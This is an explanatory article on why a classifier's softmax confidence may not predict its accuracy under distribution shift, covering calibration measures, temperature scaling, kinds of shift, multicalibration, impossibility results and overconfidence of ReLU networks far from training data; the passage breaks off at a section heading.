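# Why a model's own confidence may not predict its error under distribution shift

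## What confidence, calibration and distribution shift mean

A classifier is a program that assigns each input to one class from a fixed list. For example, it might label a photograph with an animal species, or a tissue image as tumour or normal. Most classifiers built on neural networks also give each answer a confidence, a number between 0 and 100% that users commonly read as the probability that the answer is right. Developers train a classifier on one collection of examples and validate it on further examples from the same source, but people then use it on data from somewhere else. Distribution shift is the difference between the distribution of the developers' data (the source distribution) and that of the data the classifier is used on (the target distribution).

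Many of the documented cases come from hospitals. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, trained a neural network on chest X-rays from two hospital systems. On new X-rays from the same two systems, it scored a random image with pneumonia above a random image without it 93.1% of the time. On X-rays from a third hospital system, it did so 81.5% of the time. *WILDS* (2020), a collection of datasets for studying distribution shift, lists differences in patients, slide staining and image acquisition as possible causes of such drops for tissue images. *The Impact of Scanner Domain Shift on Deep Learning Performance* (2024) compared fourteen radiology settings in which the scanner changed and found that performance fell in eleven. On average, the loss was largest for MRI and very small for CT.

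Measuring a drop in accuracy like this requires labelled images from the new hospital, and a specialist has to spend time labelling each one. Unlabelled images are plentiful, and the classifier gives a confidence for each, so we could estimate its accuracy at the new hospital by averaging those confidences. An average of 95% would predict about five errors per hundred images. Whether this estimate is right depends first on what a confidence means.

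### From logits to confidence

The last layer of a classifying network outputs one raw score per class, called a logit, which can be positive or negative. The softmax function turns the logits into positive numbers that sum to 1. It raises e (about 2.718) to the power of each logit, then divides each result by the total. Suppose a classifier sorts white blood cells into three types and outputs the logits 3, 1 and 0 for one image. The exponentials are 20.1, 2.7 and 1, which add up to 23.8, so the three classes receive 84.4%, 11.4% and 4.2%. The classifier predicts the class with the largest share, and that share, 84.4%, is its softmax confidence.

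Only the differences between logits matter. Logits of 103, 101 and 100 give the same percentages as 3, 1 and 0, so the confidence measures how far the winning class leads the others on the list. The formula has no term for "none of these". Small changes in the logits can also have large effects. Raising the top logit from 3 to 5 lifts the confidence from 84.4% to 97.6%. *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (Hendrycks and Gimpel, 2016) gives this fast growth of the exponential as a reason why softmax classifiers often give wrong answers with high confidence.

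Language models also use the softmax function. Their classes are the entries in the model's vocabulary, and the softmax gives a probability for each possible next token, which is a word or piece of a word (Mattei and Loureiro, 2026, *The Well-Tempered Classifier*).

This arithmetic does not guarantee that 84.4% is the model's probability of being right. A model is calibrated if its confidence matches that probability, which has to be tested empirically.

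### Calibration and how to measure it

Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, gave the definition that most later work uses. A classifier has perfect calibration if, for every confidence level p,

P(answer is right | confidence = p) = p.

If a classifier is calibrated, about eighty of every hundred answers it gives with 80% confidence are right. That proportion is defined over a particular distribution of inputs and labels, so a classifier is calibrated only with respect to a given distribution.

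With finite data one has to group answers of similar confidence. The expected calibration error (ECE) takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group and averages these gaps, weighting each group by its size:

ECE = Σ (answers in group / all answers) × |accuracy of group − average confidence of group|.

Here is a small invented case with 100 answers.

| Confidence range | Answers | Average confidence | Right answers | Accuracy | Gap |
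|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50–70% | 20 | 60% | 13 | 65% | 5 points |
| 70–90% | 30 | 80% | 21 | 70% | 10 points |
| 90–100% | 50 | 96% | 44 | 88% | 8 points |

The ECE is 0.2 × 5 + 0.3 × 10 + 0.5 × 8 = 8 percentage points. Over all 100 answers, average confidence is 84% and accuracy is 78%, a difference of 6 points. This is smaller than the ECE because the lowest group is underconfident, which offsets some of the overconfidence in the other two. The overall difference can never exceed the ECE, because the ECE averages absolute gaps, which cannot cancel.

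Calibration is the only reason to read a model's average confidence as its accuracy. If a model is perfectly calibrated, a share p of the answers it gives with confidence p is right. Averaging over all of its answers therefore gives an accuracy equal to the average confidence. This argument applies only to a distribution on which the model is calibrated, and a model calibrated on one distribution may not be calibrated on another.

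A model's average confidence can correctly predict its overall accuracy even when the model is miscalibrated, if its overconfidence and underconfidence cancel out. Suppose half the answers have 60% confidence and 80% accuracy, while the other half have 90% confidence and 70% accuracy. Average confidence and accuracy are both 75%, yet the ECE is 20 points.

Published ECE figures should be interpreted with some care. Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?*, note that the choice of groups can affect the result and that the measure is sensitive to small test sets. With a single group, the ECE is just the gap between average confidence and accuracy. The definition of confidence also varies between papers. Koyun (2026), in *PRISM*, a benchmark of image models for pathology, uses the probability of the top class for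 tasks with more than two classes, but the probability of the positive class for tasks with two.

### Overconfidence and temperature scaling

In 2005, researchers found that neural networks typically gave well-calibrated probabilities on two-class tasks. In 2017, Guo and colleagues found that newer networks mostly did not give well-calibrated probabilities. On CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 categories, a five-layer network of an older design had an ECE of 4.85%. A 110-layer network was more accurate, but its ECE was 16.53% and its average confidence was well above its accuracy. Calibration was worse in deeper and wider networks, and in those trained with batch normalisation (a technique that stabilises training) or weaker penalties on large weights, though the paper did not claim that any of these caused the problem.

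One proposed cause of overconfidence is the training loss, which rewards putting high probability on the correct class. Once a network classifies nearly every training example correctly, it can lower that loss further by becoming more confident. In one training run, the network's error on test images fell from 29% to 27% while it was overfitting this loss, so it got better at choosing classes even as its probabilities got worse.

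Guo and colleagues recommended temperature scaling as a remedy, which means dividing every logit by the same number T, the temperature, before applying the softmax. In the blood-cell example, T = 2 turns the logits 3, 1 and 0 into 1.5, 0.5 and 0, and the confidence drops from 84.4% to 62.9%. T = 0.5 raises it to 98.0%. Neither changes the order of the classes, so the model's answers and accuracy stay the same. Developers choose the T that gives the lowest loss on labelled validation data. For the 110-layer network, temperature scaling cut the ECE from 16.53% to 1.26%.

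Mattei and Loureiro trace temperature scaling back to a 1958 test of calibration by the statistician David Cox. They also describe a more recent variant that picks the temperature T so that average confidence equals accuracy on the validation set. Matching confidence to accuracy on familiar data is easy, as long as the validation set is large enough to contain some mistakes. If it contains none, the best-fitting temperature approaches zero and every confidence approaches 100%. The other condition, which Guo and colleagues stated as an assumption, is that training, validation and test data all come from the same distribution.

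Neural networks can be underconfident as well as overconfident. Roschewitz and colleagues found that image classifiers fine-tuned from foundation models (large networks pretrained on broad data) were consistently better calibrated than classifiers trained from scratch. Koyun trained linear classifiers on the frozen outputs of eight foundation models, using six tissue datasets and six amounts of labelled data, and found underconfidence in 252 of the 288 combinations. The large calibration errors at small amounts of data came from strong regularisation of the linear classifier, which kept its probabilities close together. The direction of the error therefore depends on how the model was trained, and one cannot correct for it by routinely lowering the model's confidence.

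### Calibration is not ranking ability

Calibration concerns the level of a model's confidences. Ranking ability, a separate property, is how well those confidences separate right answers from wrong ones, whatever their level. The usual measure is AUROC, which here is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. Confidences assigned at random give an AUROC of 50%.

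If 80% of the tissue images in a collection are normal, a classifier that labels every image "normal" with 80% confidence is perfectly calibrated. Its AUROC is only 50%, because its confidence is the same for every image. Real models can come close to this. In Koyun's benchmark, a linear classifier on top of CLIP, a general-purpose image and text model, was trained to recognize seven classes of breast tissue from 33 labelled examples. It put 92% of the test images into one class. Of the eight models, it was the worst at telling the classes apart but the best calibrated after temperature scaling.

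Suppose a classifier answers 100 questions, with 99% confidence on the 70 it gets right and 95% on the 30 it gets wrong. Its AUROC is 100%, but its average confidence is 97.8%, so we would expect about two errors instead of 30. Hendrycks and Gimpel measured a milder version of this in 2016. Their classifier's confidence separated right from wrong answers on handwritten digits with an AUROC of 97%, but the wrong answers had an average confidence of 86%.

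Measures of ranking cannot detect such an excess because, as *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs* (2026) explains, any transformation that raises or lowers confidences while keeping their order leaves the accuracy of the selected answers unchanged. A change of equipment can alter calibration with little effect on ranking. In *Scanner-Induced Domain Shifts Undermine the Robustness of Pathology Foundation Models* (2026), Thiringer, Gustafsson and colleagues scanned the same 384 breast cancer slides on five scanners. AUROC, which in their study measures how well the predictions separate the diagnostic classes, stayed largely similar across scanners, while calibration varied.

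Which property matters depends on the use. One common use is abstention, also called selective answering or selective classification, in which the system releases an answer only if its confidence passes a threshold and otherwise withholds it, perhaps handing the case to a person. *Reading Calibrated Uncertainty from Language Model Trajectories* (2026) traces the idea to work by Chow in 1970 and describes its two measures. Coverage is the share of inputs that receive an answer, and selective risk is the average loss on those inputs, such as the error rate. Abstention works well when confidence ranks right answers above wrong ones. With a threshold of 97%, the overconfident classifier above would release its 70 right answers and withhold all 30 wrong ones. With the classifier that always outputs 80%, any threshold would release either every answer or none.

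The level of confidence can matter again when someone sets the threshold for answering. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) treats learning an informative score, calibrating it and applying a threshold as separate operations. If a right answer gains one point and a wrong one loses nine, answering raises the expected score only when the probability of being right is above 90%. Under that rule, the overconfident classifier releases all 100 answers, including thirty errors, and scores minus 200. Anyone with labelled examples could find a better threshold by trial, but without them the rule needs confidences that match the probability of being right.

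Forecasting accuracy on a whole dataset, by contrast, requires average confidence to match accuracy, but it doesn't require the confidence scores to rank individual predictions. The classifier that always outputs 80% forecasts its own accuracy perfectly on the collection where 80% of images are normal. But it would also forecast 80% at every other hospital, regardless of how many images showed tumours.

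### Kinds of shift

How such a forecast can fail depends on what has changed. The joint distribution of an input x and its label y factors in two ways. The first is P(x)P(y|x), the distribution of inputs times the probability of each label given the input. The second is P(y)P(x|y), the frequency of each class times the distribution of inputs within that class.

Under covariate shift, P(x) changes and P(y|x) stays the same. A wildlife camera installed in a new place records different light, angles and vegetation, but the correct label for a picture of a fox is still "fox". The rescanned slides of Thiringer and colleagues come close to a pure case, since the tissue was identical. However, one of the five scanners reached only half the magnification of the others, so some of its images may be harder to diagnose with certainty.

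Under label shift, P(y) changes and P(x|y) stays the same. For example, influenza becomes more common in winter, but each case looks much as it did in summer. Prevalence can also differ greatly between sites. In the three hospital systems that Zech and colleagues compared, pneumonia was present in 34.2% of the chest X-rays from Mount Sinai in New York, 1.2% of those from the US National Institutes of Health and 1.0% of those from an Indiana network. If a certain shadow on the image were ten times as common with pneumonia as without it at both Mount Sinai and Indiana, then by Bayes' rule a patient with that shadow would have an 84% chance of pneumonia at Mount Sinai and a 9% chance in Indiana. A model that gave such patients 84% confidence would be correctly calibrated at Mount Sinai but badly overconfident in Indiana.

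Under concept shift, P(y|x) changes. It also changes under label shift, as the pneumonia example shows, but there the new class frequencies account for the entire change. Concept shift typically involves a change in what the label means. For example, one customer gives "decent shoes" five stars and another gives them three. Koyun compared this kind of change with a change of hospital. When classifiers moved between five hospitals that shared one definition of tumour, the eight models' average AUROC for separating the classes ranged from 0.885 to 0.996. When they moved between tasks with different definitions, such as from tumours in lymph nodes to types of polyp, it was about 0.50, no better than guessing.

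Real distribution shifts tend to combine these changes. Zech and colleagues' Mount Sinai patients were on average over thirteen years older than those at the other two sites. Human curators read the reports to assign labels in Indiana, while two different language-processing systems did so elsewhere. Inputs, class frequencies and the working definition of "pneumonia" may all have differed.

The last case is an input that belongs to none of the classes a classifier can choose from. Hendrycks and Gimpel showed letters and random noise to a classifier of handwritten digits. The softmax still had to divide 100% among the ten digits. "Error" has no ordinary meaning here, because no correct answer was available. If a tenth of the images at a new site are of this kind, one analyst may count them all as errors, which caps accuracy at 90%, and another may leave them out. The two will then report different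 accuracies for the same model on the same images.

The common label "out-of-distribution" (OOD) doesn't distinguish these cases. Hendrycks and Gimpel applied it to the letters and to product reviews given to a classifier trained on film reviews. A product review is still positive or negative, so accuracy on it is well defined and a forecast can be right or wrong. Accuracy on the letters is undefined until someone decides what counts as a correct response.

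## Why calibration on familiar data does not settle accuracy on new data

Suppose one hospital tests a tumour classifier on its own labelled images and finds that it is calibrated. A second hospital runs the same classifier on unlabelled images, gets an average confidence of 90%, and expects about 90% of the answers to be right. This assumes that the classifier is still calibrated on the second hospital's images, but the first hospital's labels are evidence only of calibration on its own images. Checking the assumption directly would require labelling the second hospital's images, which it is trying to avoid.

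### How a change in the mix breaks calibration

Calibration is a property of averages, so inputs with the same confidence value can have very different chances of a right answer. Suppose a classifier gives 80% confidence to a set of images, half from younger patients and half from older patients. If it is right on 95% of the younger patients' images and 65% of the older patients' images, its average accuracy is 80%, and a calibration test detects no problem.

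The second hospital has more older patients, who account for 80% of its images at this confidence level. Accuracy there is 0.2 × 95% + 0.8 × 65% = 71%. The confidence is still 80% because the classifier has not changed, and its accuracy within each age group is also the same as before. If younger patients had accounted for 80% of these images instead, accuracy would have been 89% and the classifier would have looked underconfident.

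With two groups, the resulting error is the change in one group's share times the difference between the groups' accuracies. Here that is 0.3 × 30 points, or 9 points. An overall calibration test shows neither the change in share nor the difference in accuracy.

Statisticians call the loss from such hidden differences grouping loss. Perez-Lebel, Le Morvan and Varoquaux (2022) pointed out in *Beyond calibration* that many methods could estimate miscalibration but none could estimate grouping loss in standard settings. They built an approximate estimator and found grouping loss in modern image and language networks, notably under distribution shift. Temperature scaling does not reduce grouping loss in a two-class problem. Two images with the same confidence before scaling also have the same confidence after it, so scaling cannot separate the younger patients' images from the older patients'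 images.

### When the forecast is right

There are conditions under which average confidence does carry over. Under covariate shift, a fixed classifier has the same chance of being right on any given input in both places. Write r(x) for that chance minus the classifier's confidence on x. Write w(x) for how many times more common x is in the target than in the source. Then

accuracy on target − average confidence on target = average over the source of w(x) × r(x).

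In the example, the younger patients' images have r = +15 points and w = 0.2/0.5 = 0.4. The older patients' images have r = −15 points and w = 0.8/0.5 = 1.6. The average is 0.5 × 0.4 × 15 − 0.5 × 1.6 × 15 = −9 points, which is the gap between 71% and 80%.

If confidence equals the true chance of being right for every input, then r is zero everywhere and no change in the mix of inputs can matter. This is a much stronger requirement than calibration. It is also enough for r to average zero within every group whose share changes, if the mix inside each group stays the same. A classifier that gave 95% confidence on the younger patients' images and 65% on the older patients' would have correctly forecast 71% accuracy at the second hospital. Ordinary calibration is enough only if the shift changes how many inputs fall at each confidence level but not the mix of inputs at each level.

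The formula also works only if the source could have produced every target input. For an input that never occurs in the source, w(x) has no finite value, and the source labels contain no direct evidence about r(x).

### Multicalibration

Nobody can verify that a model's confidence is right for every individual image, but multicalibration aims to make it right for each of many groups. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues introduced multicalibration in 2018 as a standard of fairness, out of concern that predictions can be calibrated overall but systematically wrong for a minority. Kim, Kern and colleagues found in *Universal adaptability* (2022) that it also protects forecasts against covariate shift.

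Their definition starts from a collection C of functions, each of which assigns a weight to every input. A function might give weight 1 to patients over 75 and 0 to everyone else, or it might rise smoothly with age. A predictor p is multicalibrated up to a tolerance α if, for every function c in C,

|average over the source of c(x) × (y − p(x))| ≤ α.

Let y be 1 when the classifier's answer is right and 0 when it is wrong, and let p be the classifier's confidence. The left side is then the formula for the forecasting error, with c in place of w. If C contains the true w, the forecast on the target is off by at most α, even though the developers had no target data when they built the predictor. If C contains only an approximation of w, the bound loosens by the size of the approximation error. This condition is multiaccuracy, the weaker form of multicalibration. The stronger form also requires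 calibration at each confidence level within each group.

Developers can produce such a predictor with the MCBoost algorithm. It uses regression to find a function in C on which the current predictions are off, corrects the predictions in that direction, and repeats until it finds no violation larger than the tolerance.

Kim and colleagues tested the approach on two US health surveys linked to death records. They forecast a death rate, but the same mathematics applies to accuracy. Of the 20,050 adults in the source survey, 13.7% were 75 or older, compared with 6.8% in the target survey. Fifteen-year mortality was 27.7% in the source and 17.6% in the target. They trained a random forest (a model that combines many decision trees) on the source and averaged its predictions over the target, which gave a rate 1.1 percentage points too high. Multicalibration cut the error to 0.5 points. For people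 aged 18 to 24, of whom 2.2% died, it cut the overestimate from 6.0 points to 1.8. For people aged 75 and over, however, it increased the error from 0.5 points to 2.2.

The main drawback is that someone has to choose C before seeing the target. In a second experiment, Kim and colleagues took survey data on voting and simulated increasingly severe shifts. They multicalibrated one version of the predictor with linear regression and another with decision trees. The decision-tree version had low error when a decision tree had generated the shift, but considerable error when a logistic formula had. A larger C offers more protection, but each extra group needs enough labelled source examples to measure its error, and no C can cover a group that is missing from the source.

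Multicalibration also assumes covariate shift, in which the label probabilities given the input stay fixed. Two later papers keep this assumption and require the developer to choose the class of functions. *HappyMap* (2023) extended the guarantee from estimating averages to prediction and to quantifying uncertainty. *Multicalibration Boosting* (2026) extended it to a broader family of error measures, and cites studies from 2022 and 2025 in which multicalibrated predictors matched or beat methods that reweight the source data for each new target.

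### Calibration at several sites

A developer who has labelled data from several hospitals can check calibration at each of them, without guessing which groups matter. *On Calibration and Out-of-domain Generalization* (Wald, Feder and colleagues, 2021) proposes this as a test of whether a model will work well elsewhere. In its example, a classifier gives some patients a 90% probability of being ill. In one hospital 85% of these patients are ill, and in another 95% are. If the hospitals contribute equal numbers of them, the classifier looks perfectly calibrated on the pooled data. The difference between hospitals suggests that the classifier relies on features whose relation to the illness varies from place to place, such as the marks that technicians put on X-rays. The paper calls such a relation a spurious correlation.

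A classifier that is calibrated at each of several hospitals is also calibrated on any mixture of their patients. At every confidence level, its accuracy at each hospital equals its confidence, so any weighted average of those accuracies does too. But a new hospital's patients may not resemble any mixture of patients from the old ones.

Wald and colleagues proved a theorem for a simplified setting in which each class is equally common at every hospital and the features follow bell curves that depend on the class. Some features behave the same way everywhere, while d others are spurious and vary by hospital. If a linear classifier is calibrated at more than 2d hospitals, then, except in degenerate cases, it must give zero weight to all d spurious features. It is then also calibrated at every other hospital of this kind. With 50 spurious features, the theorem would require labelled data from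 more than 100 hospitals.

Their experiments used far more complicated models. In one, they coloured handwritten digits red or green so that colour helped to predict the label in the training data but was misleading in the test data. They trained 300 models in different ways, and those with lower average calibration error across the training environments tended to be more accurate on the test data (the correlation between calibration error and accuracy was −0.92). In another experiment, on tissue images, penalising miscalibration at each training hospital raised accuracy at an unseen hospital from 66.7% to 75.8%.

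Those gains in accuracy are good evidence that calibration at several sites is a useful sign of robustness, but they do not show that average confidence at a new site will equal accuracy there. Wald and colleagues regard the theorem as motivation for the method, not a full justification, since it covers only linear models with unlimited data.

### What unlabelled data cannot determine

Kim and colleagues' guarantee holds under covariate shift. In general, the second hospital cannot tell from its unlabelled images whether covariate shift has occurred, and a small example shows why.

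Suppose an input has two possible values, a and b, and there are two equally common classes, 0 and 1. The value a occurs in 90% of class 0 and 40% of class 1. The classifier predicts 0 for a and 1 for b. It is right on 90% of class 0 and 60% of class 1, so its accuracy on the source data is 75%.

By Bayes' rule, 69.2% of the source inputs with value a belong to class 0, and 85.7% of those with value b belong to class 1. If the classifier uses these numbers as its confidences, it is calibrated on the source data. It even meets the stricter condition that confidence equals the true chance of being right for every source input.

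In the target data, the share of a rises from 65% to 80%. Under covariate shift, the chance of being right on each value stays the same, so accuracy is 0.8 × 69.2% + 0.2 × 85.7% = 72.5%. Under label shift, the class frequencies change instead. If q is the new share of class 0, then 0.9q + 0.4(1 − q) must equal 0.8, so q is 80%. The classifier is still right on 90% of class 0 and 60% of class 1, so accuracy is 0.8 × 90% + 0.2 × 60% = 84%.

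| | Source | Target under covariate shift | Target under label shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of inputs with value a | 65% | 80% | 80% |
| Share of class 0 | 50% | 58.2% | 80% |
| Accuracy on a | 69.2% | 69.2% | 90% |
| Accuracy on b | 85.7% | 85.7% | 60% |
| Overall accuracy | 75% | 72.5% | 84% |
| Average confidence | 75% | 72.5% | 72.5% |

Unlabelled target data would look the same in both cases, with 80% a and 20% b. Collecting more inputs would only make the estimates of those shares more precise. Average confidence is 72.5% in both cases, which equals accuracy under covariate shift but is 11.5 points too low under label shift. Under label shift, confidence also falls by 2.5 points while accuracy rises by 9.

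Unlabelled data can sometimes rule out one explanation for the shift. Label shift alone can only produce a share of *a* between 40% and 90%, so a share of 95% would rule it out. Covariate shift allows the inputs to change in any way, so no share of *a* can rule it out. If concept shift is also possible, accuracy on the target data could be anything from 0 to 100%.

*Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2022) proves the general result. With unlimited data, we would know the joint distribution of inputs and labels in the source and the distribution of inputs in the target. A quantity is identifiable if this knowledge, together with our assumptions about the shift, leaves only one possible value for it. Proposition 1 states that the target accuracy of an arbitrary classifier is identifiable if and only if the target label probabilities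 given the input, P(y|x), are identifiable.

If we know P(y|x) on the target, we can compute any classifier's accuracy there. Without it, we cannot do this for every classifier. Suppose that two different sets of target label probabilities, P and P′, both fit everything we know. We can then construct a classifier that answers 0 wherever P gives class 1 a higher probability than P′ does, and 1 wherever P gives class 1 a lower probability. This classifier makes more errors if P is true than if P′ is true, so its accuracy has two possible values, and we cannot tell from the available data which is correct.

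The proposition is about classifiers in general, and a particular classifier's accuracy may still be identifiable. Its accuracy might be lower under P than under P′ on some inputs and higher on others, by amounts that cancel. But without any assumption about the shift, every labelling of the target inputs is possible, and no classifier's accuracy is identifiable.

Knowing that the model is calibrated on the source does not help either. We can compute source calibration from the source distribution and the model's outputs, and we already know both completely under the proposition's assumptions.

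Garg and colleagues conclude that no single method of estimating accuracy can work for every kind of shift. In the example, a method that correctly returns 72.5% under covariate shift must also return 72.5% under label shift, because it receives the same data. *Importance Weighting for Unlabeled-unlabeled Learning under Distribution Shift* (Kumagai, Iwata and colleagues, 2026) describes the type of shift as generally difficult or impossible to identify from unlabelled data. Its method does not assume a type of shift, but it needs a little information about the target's labels, in the form of two small sets of target inputs in which the classes occur in different, known proportions.

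### Impossibility theorems for domain adaptation

Garg and colleagues studied how to estimate a classifier's accuracy on target data. In general, this is at least as hard as the earlier problem of domain adaptation, in which a learner uses labelled source data and unlabelled target data to find a classifier that works well on the target. Someone who could determine the target accuracy of any classifier could solve that problem by comparing all the candidates and choosing the best.

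*Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* (Ben-David, Luu and colleagues, 2010) examines three assumptions that researchers used to justify adaptation. The first is covariate shift, the second is that the source and target inputs have similar distributions, and the third is that some classifier from a simple family known to the learner has low error on both source and target. The paper proves that no algorithm without labelled target examples is guaranteed to succeed under covariate shift and only one of the other two assumptions.

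In one of their examples, the inputs are evenly spaced points on a line. The source contains only the odd-numbered points, all in class 0, and the target contains only the even-numbered points, all in class 1. Covariate shift holds because no point has different label probabilities in the two distributions. If the spacing is small, the distributions are also very similar, since any stretch of the line contains nearly the same share of the source as of the target. Yet a learner that sees only class 0 in the source will predict 0 everywhere and be wrong on every target input. If it predicts with 100% confidence, it is perfectly calibrated on the source but overestimates its accuracy on the target by 100 percentage points.

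The source and target in the example have no points in common, but Ben-David and colleagues note that giving every missing point a very small probability would not change the outcome. The example lacks a simple classifier that does well on both distributions, and checking for one requires target labels.

The example also shows that covariate shift is a weak assumption when inputs are complex. It links the two distributions only at identical inputs. If there are far more possible inputs than samples, as with photographs, the same input will rarely appear in both the source and target samples, and almost any labelling of the target sample is then compatible with covariate shift. To generalise from one tissue image to another, we must also assume that similar images have similar label probabilities. Ben-David and Urner, in *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation*, found that even under very strong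 assumptions about how source and target are related, the number of samples needed can grow without limit as the number of possible inputs grows. In some settings, most of those samples can be unlabelled target inputs, which are easier to collect.

### Are natural shifts less arbitrary?

These results allow for shifts that no hospital will encounter. Real tumours do not alternate with healthy tissue at every other point on a line. Ben-David and colleagues accepted that adaptation often works in practice, and attributed its success to some similarity between the source and the target. If most natural shifts preserve such a similarity, an estimator might be reliable even if no one can say exactly why.

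There is good evidence that confidence can help estimate accuracy under some shifts. Garg and colleagues tested a method that estimates accuracy as the share of target inputs whose confidence score exceeds a threshold fitted on the source data. Its estimates were off by an average of 0.8 percentage points on new versions of ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, and 1.6 points on Amazon reviews from new reviewers. An estimator that does this well is useful, even if it could fail in the worst case described by the theorems.

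The same method did much worse on another kind of shift, in which the classes keep their names but the target images show subtypes that were absent from training. For example, the class "dog" might contain different breeds in the source and target data. On four datasets of this kind, the average error ranged from 6.6 to 18.3 points. Such shifts can arise without an adversary, so restricting attention to natural shifts does not remove the problem. Small errors on past shifts are evidence about a new shift only if there is reason to think the new one is similar.

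The productive response to the impossibility theorems has been to look for good assumptions. *Domain Adaptation with Asymmetrically-Relaxed Distribution Alignment* (2019) accepts that target accuracy cannot be guaranteed without assumptions, but points out that well-chosen ones can give useful guarantees. Ben-David and colleagues proposed that an expert in the field should be able to judge whether an assumption holds for the task at hand, and that the assumption should have a precise mathematical form and be strong enough to support a guarantee. In 2010 they thought that very few of the assumptions in use met all three requirements.

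An expert can at least judge whether covariate shift or label shift is plausible. A clinic entering the influenza season may have good reason to expect label shift. If its inputs were the a and b of the example, it could solve for q as above and forecast 84% accuracy without any target labels. This works because a is more common in one class than in the other; if a were equally common in both, its share would not depend on q. If the clinic instead used the model's average confidence as its forecast, it would get 72.5% and would have assumed covariate shift, perhaps without realising it.

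An expert would often have to reject both assumptions. For example, the hospital systems that Zech and colleagues compared differed in several ways at once.

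## How confidence behaves far from the training data

A classifier reports a confidence even for inputs that the source distribution never produces, where the source labels give no direct evidence. Training fits the network's weights to the training examples, but those weights also determine its output for every other input. Confidence far from the training data therefore depends heavily on the form of the network, and for some networks we can work out mathematically how confidence behaves there.

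### Why confidence can rise with distance

*Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) proves that networks built with rectified linear units (ReLUs), a very common type, make predictions with nearly 100% confidence far from the training data. A ReLU passes on a positive number unchanged and replaces a negative one with zero. Between the ReLUs, the network multiplies numbers by fixed weights, adds the results and adds constants called biases. The theorem also covers networks with convolutional layers, skip connections and pooling.

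For a given input, each ReLU is either on (passing its number through) or off (outputting zero). As long as none of them switches, the network only multiplies by constants and adds, so each logit is a linear function of the input plus a constant. There are finitely many on-off patterns, so the input space splits into finitely many regions, each with its own linear formula for the logits. The regions have flat sides and are convex, meaning that a straight line between two points in a region stays inside it.

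Multiplying every value of an input x by a growing number α moves the input along a ray from the origin through x. Because the regions are convex, a ray that leaves one cannot return to it. The ray can therefore change region only a limited number of times, and beyond some distance it stays in one region.

In that last region, the logit of class k is α × s_k + b_k, where s_k is the slope along the ray and b_k is a constant. As α increases, the gap between the logit with the largest slope and every other logit grows at a constant rate. The softmax depends only on the differences between logits, so the confidence in that class tends to 100%.

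The argument fails if two classes tie for the largest slope. As long as no two classes have identical weights in the region, ties happen only in exceptional directions, so the theorem holds for "almost any" x. Hein and colleagues could hardly imagine a normally trained network having identical weights for two classes, unless its output was constant.

Suppose there are two classes, and the first class's logit exceeds the second's by 0.5α − 1. The table gives the confidence with and without a temperature of 2, which halves this difference in logits.

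| α | Logit gap | Confidence | Confidence at temperature 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 10 | 4 | 98.2% | 88.1% |
| 20 | 9 | 99.99% | 98.9% |
| 38 | 18 | above 99.99% | 99.99% |

Temperature scaling can delay the rise in confidence far from the training data, but no fixed temperature stops it. Abstaining when confidence is low doesn't help either, since inputs far enough away pass any threshold below 100%.

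Confidence can fall along part of the ray. If the formula in the example already applies at α = 1, the model predicts the second class there with 62% confidence. Its confidence falls to 50% at α = 2, and beyond that point it predicts the first class. *Confidence estimation in Deep Neural networks via density modelling* (2017) therefore goes too far in concluding that an input with larger values always gets higher confidence. However, it does show confidence rising in this way on an ordinary photograph. When the pixel values were multiplied by 0.7, 1 and 1.3, VGG-16, a standard image classifier, gave confidences of 87.9%, 92.5% and 96.9%.

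### A classifier whose confidence fades

Some classifiers do become uncertain far from their training data. A radial basis function (RBF) network computes each logit from the distances between the input and the training examples:

logit of class k = Σ a_kl × exp(−γ × distance(x, x_l)²),

where x_l is the l-th training example, a_kl is a learned weight and γ sets how quickly an example's influence fades. Far from every example, all the terms are close to zero. All the logits are then close to zero too, and the softmax gives each of the K classes a probability of about 1/K.

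Hein and colleagues worked out how far is far enough. Let A be the largest total difference between the weights of any two classes. Every class probability is within ε of 1/K if the squared distance to the nearest training example is at least

(1/γ) × log(A / log(1 + Kε)).

With ten classes, A = 100 and γ = 1, the model assigns every class a probability between 9% and 11% once the nearest training example is more than 2.64 units away. Hein and colleagues called finding neural networks with a similar guarantee a very important open problem.

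### Confidence on noise and unrelated pictures

The ReLU theorem assumes inputs that can grow without limit. Pixel values usually lie between 0 and 1, so the theorem does not directly apply to images. Hein and colleagues therefore measured confidence within that range. They trained a network on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, and gave it images that belonged to none of those classes. The table shows its average confidence after ordinary training and after two remedies described below.

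| Images | Ordinary training | Noise training | Worst-case noise training |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 test images | 94.9% | 94.6% | 94.8% |
| House numbers photographed from the street | 80.0% | 32.7% | 26.3% |
| CIFAR-100 | 76.4% | 76.1% | 76.4% |
| Classrooms | 73.8% | 73.5% | 74.5% |
| Noise | 82.5% | 10.0% | 10.0% |
| Noise optimised to raise confidence | 100.0% | 98.5% | 11.2% |

After ordinary training, one network was more confident on noise than on photographs of classrooms. The noise consisted of random pixels or shuffled training images, which were then blurred and stretched in contrast. A second network, trained on handwritten digits, had an average confidence of only 46.3% on noise, so confidence on noise varies a great deal between tasks.

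For the last row, an algorithm adjusted each noise image in 200 small steps to raise the network's confidence, changing no pixel by more than 0.3. The results still looked like noise, yet the average confidence rounded to 100.0%. Anh Nguyen, Jason Yosinski and Jeff Clune reported a similar failure in 2015, with unrecognisable "fooling images" that networks classified with high confidence. Such images prove that networks can be confident about meaningless inputs within the permitted range, but they are weak evidence about ordinary use because someone has to search for them.

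Hein and colleagues also tried the construction from their theorem, multiplying random noise images by a growing factor until the network reached 99.9% confidence, which it always did. The median factor was 1.5 for the digit network and 8.1 for the CIFAR-10 network. Forcing the pixels back into the range from 0 to 1 gave little protection by itself, since at least 98.7% of the images still had a confidence above 95% on all four datasets.

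### Training for low confidence

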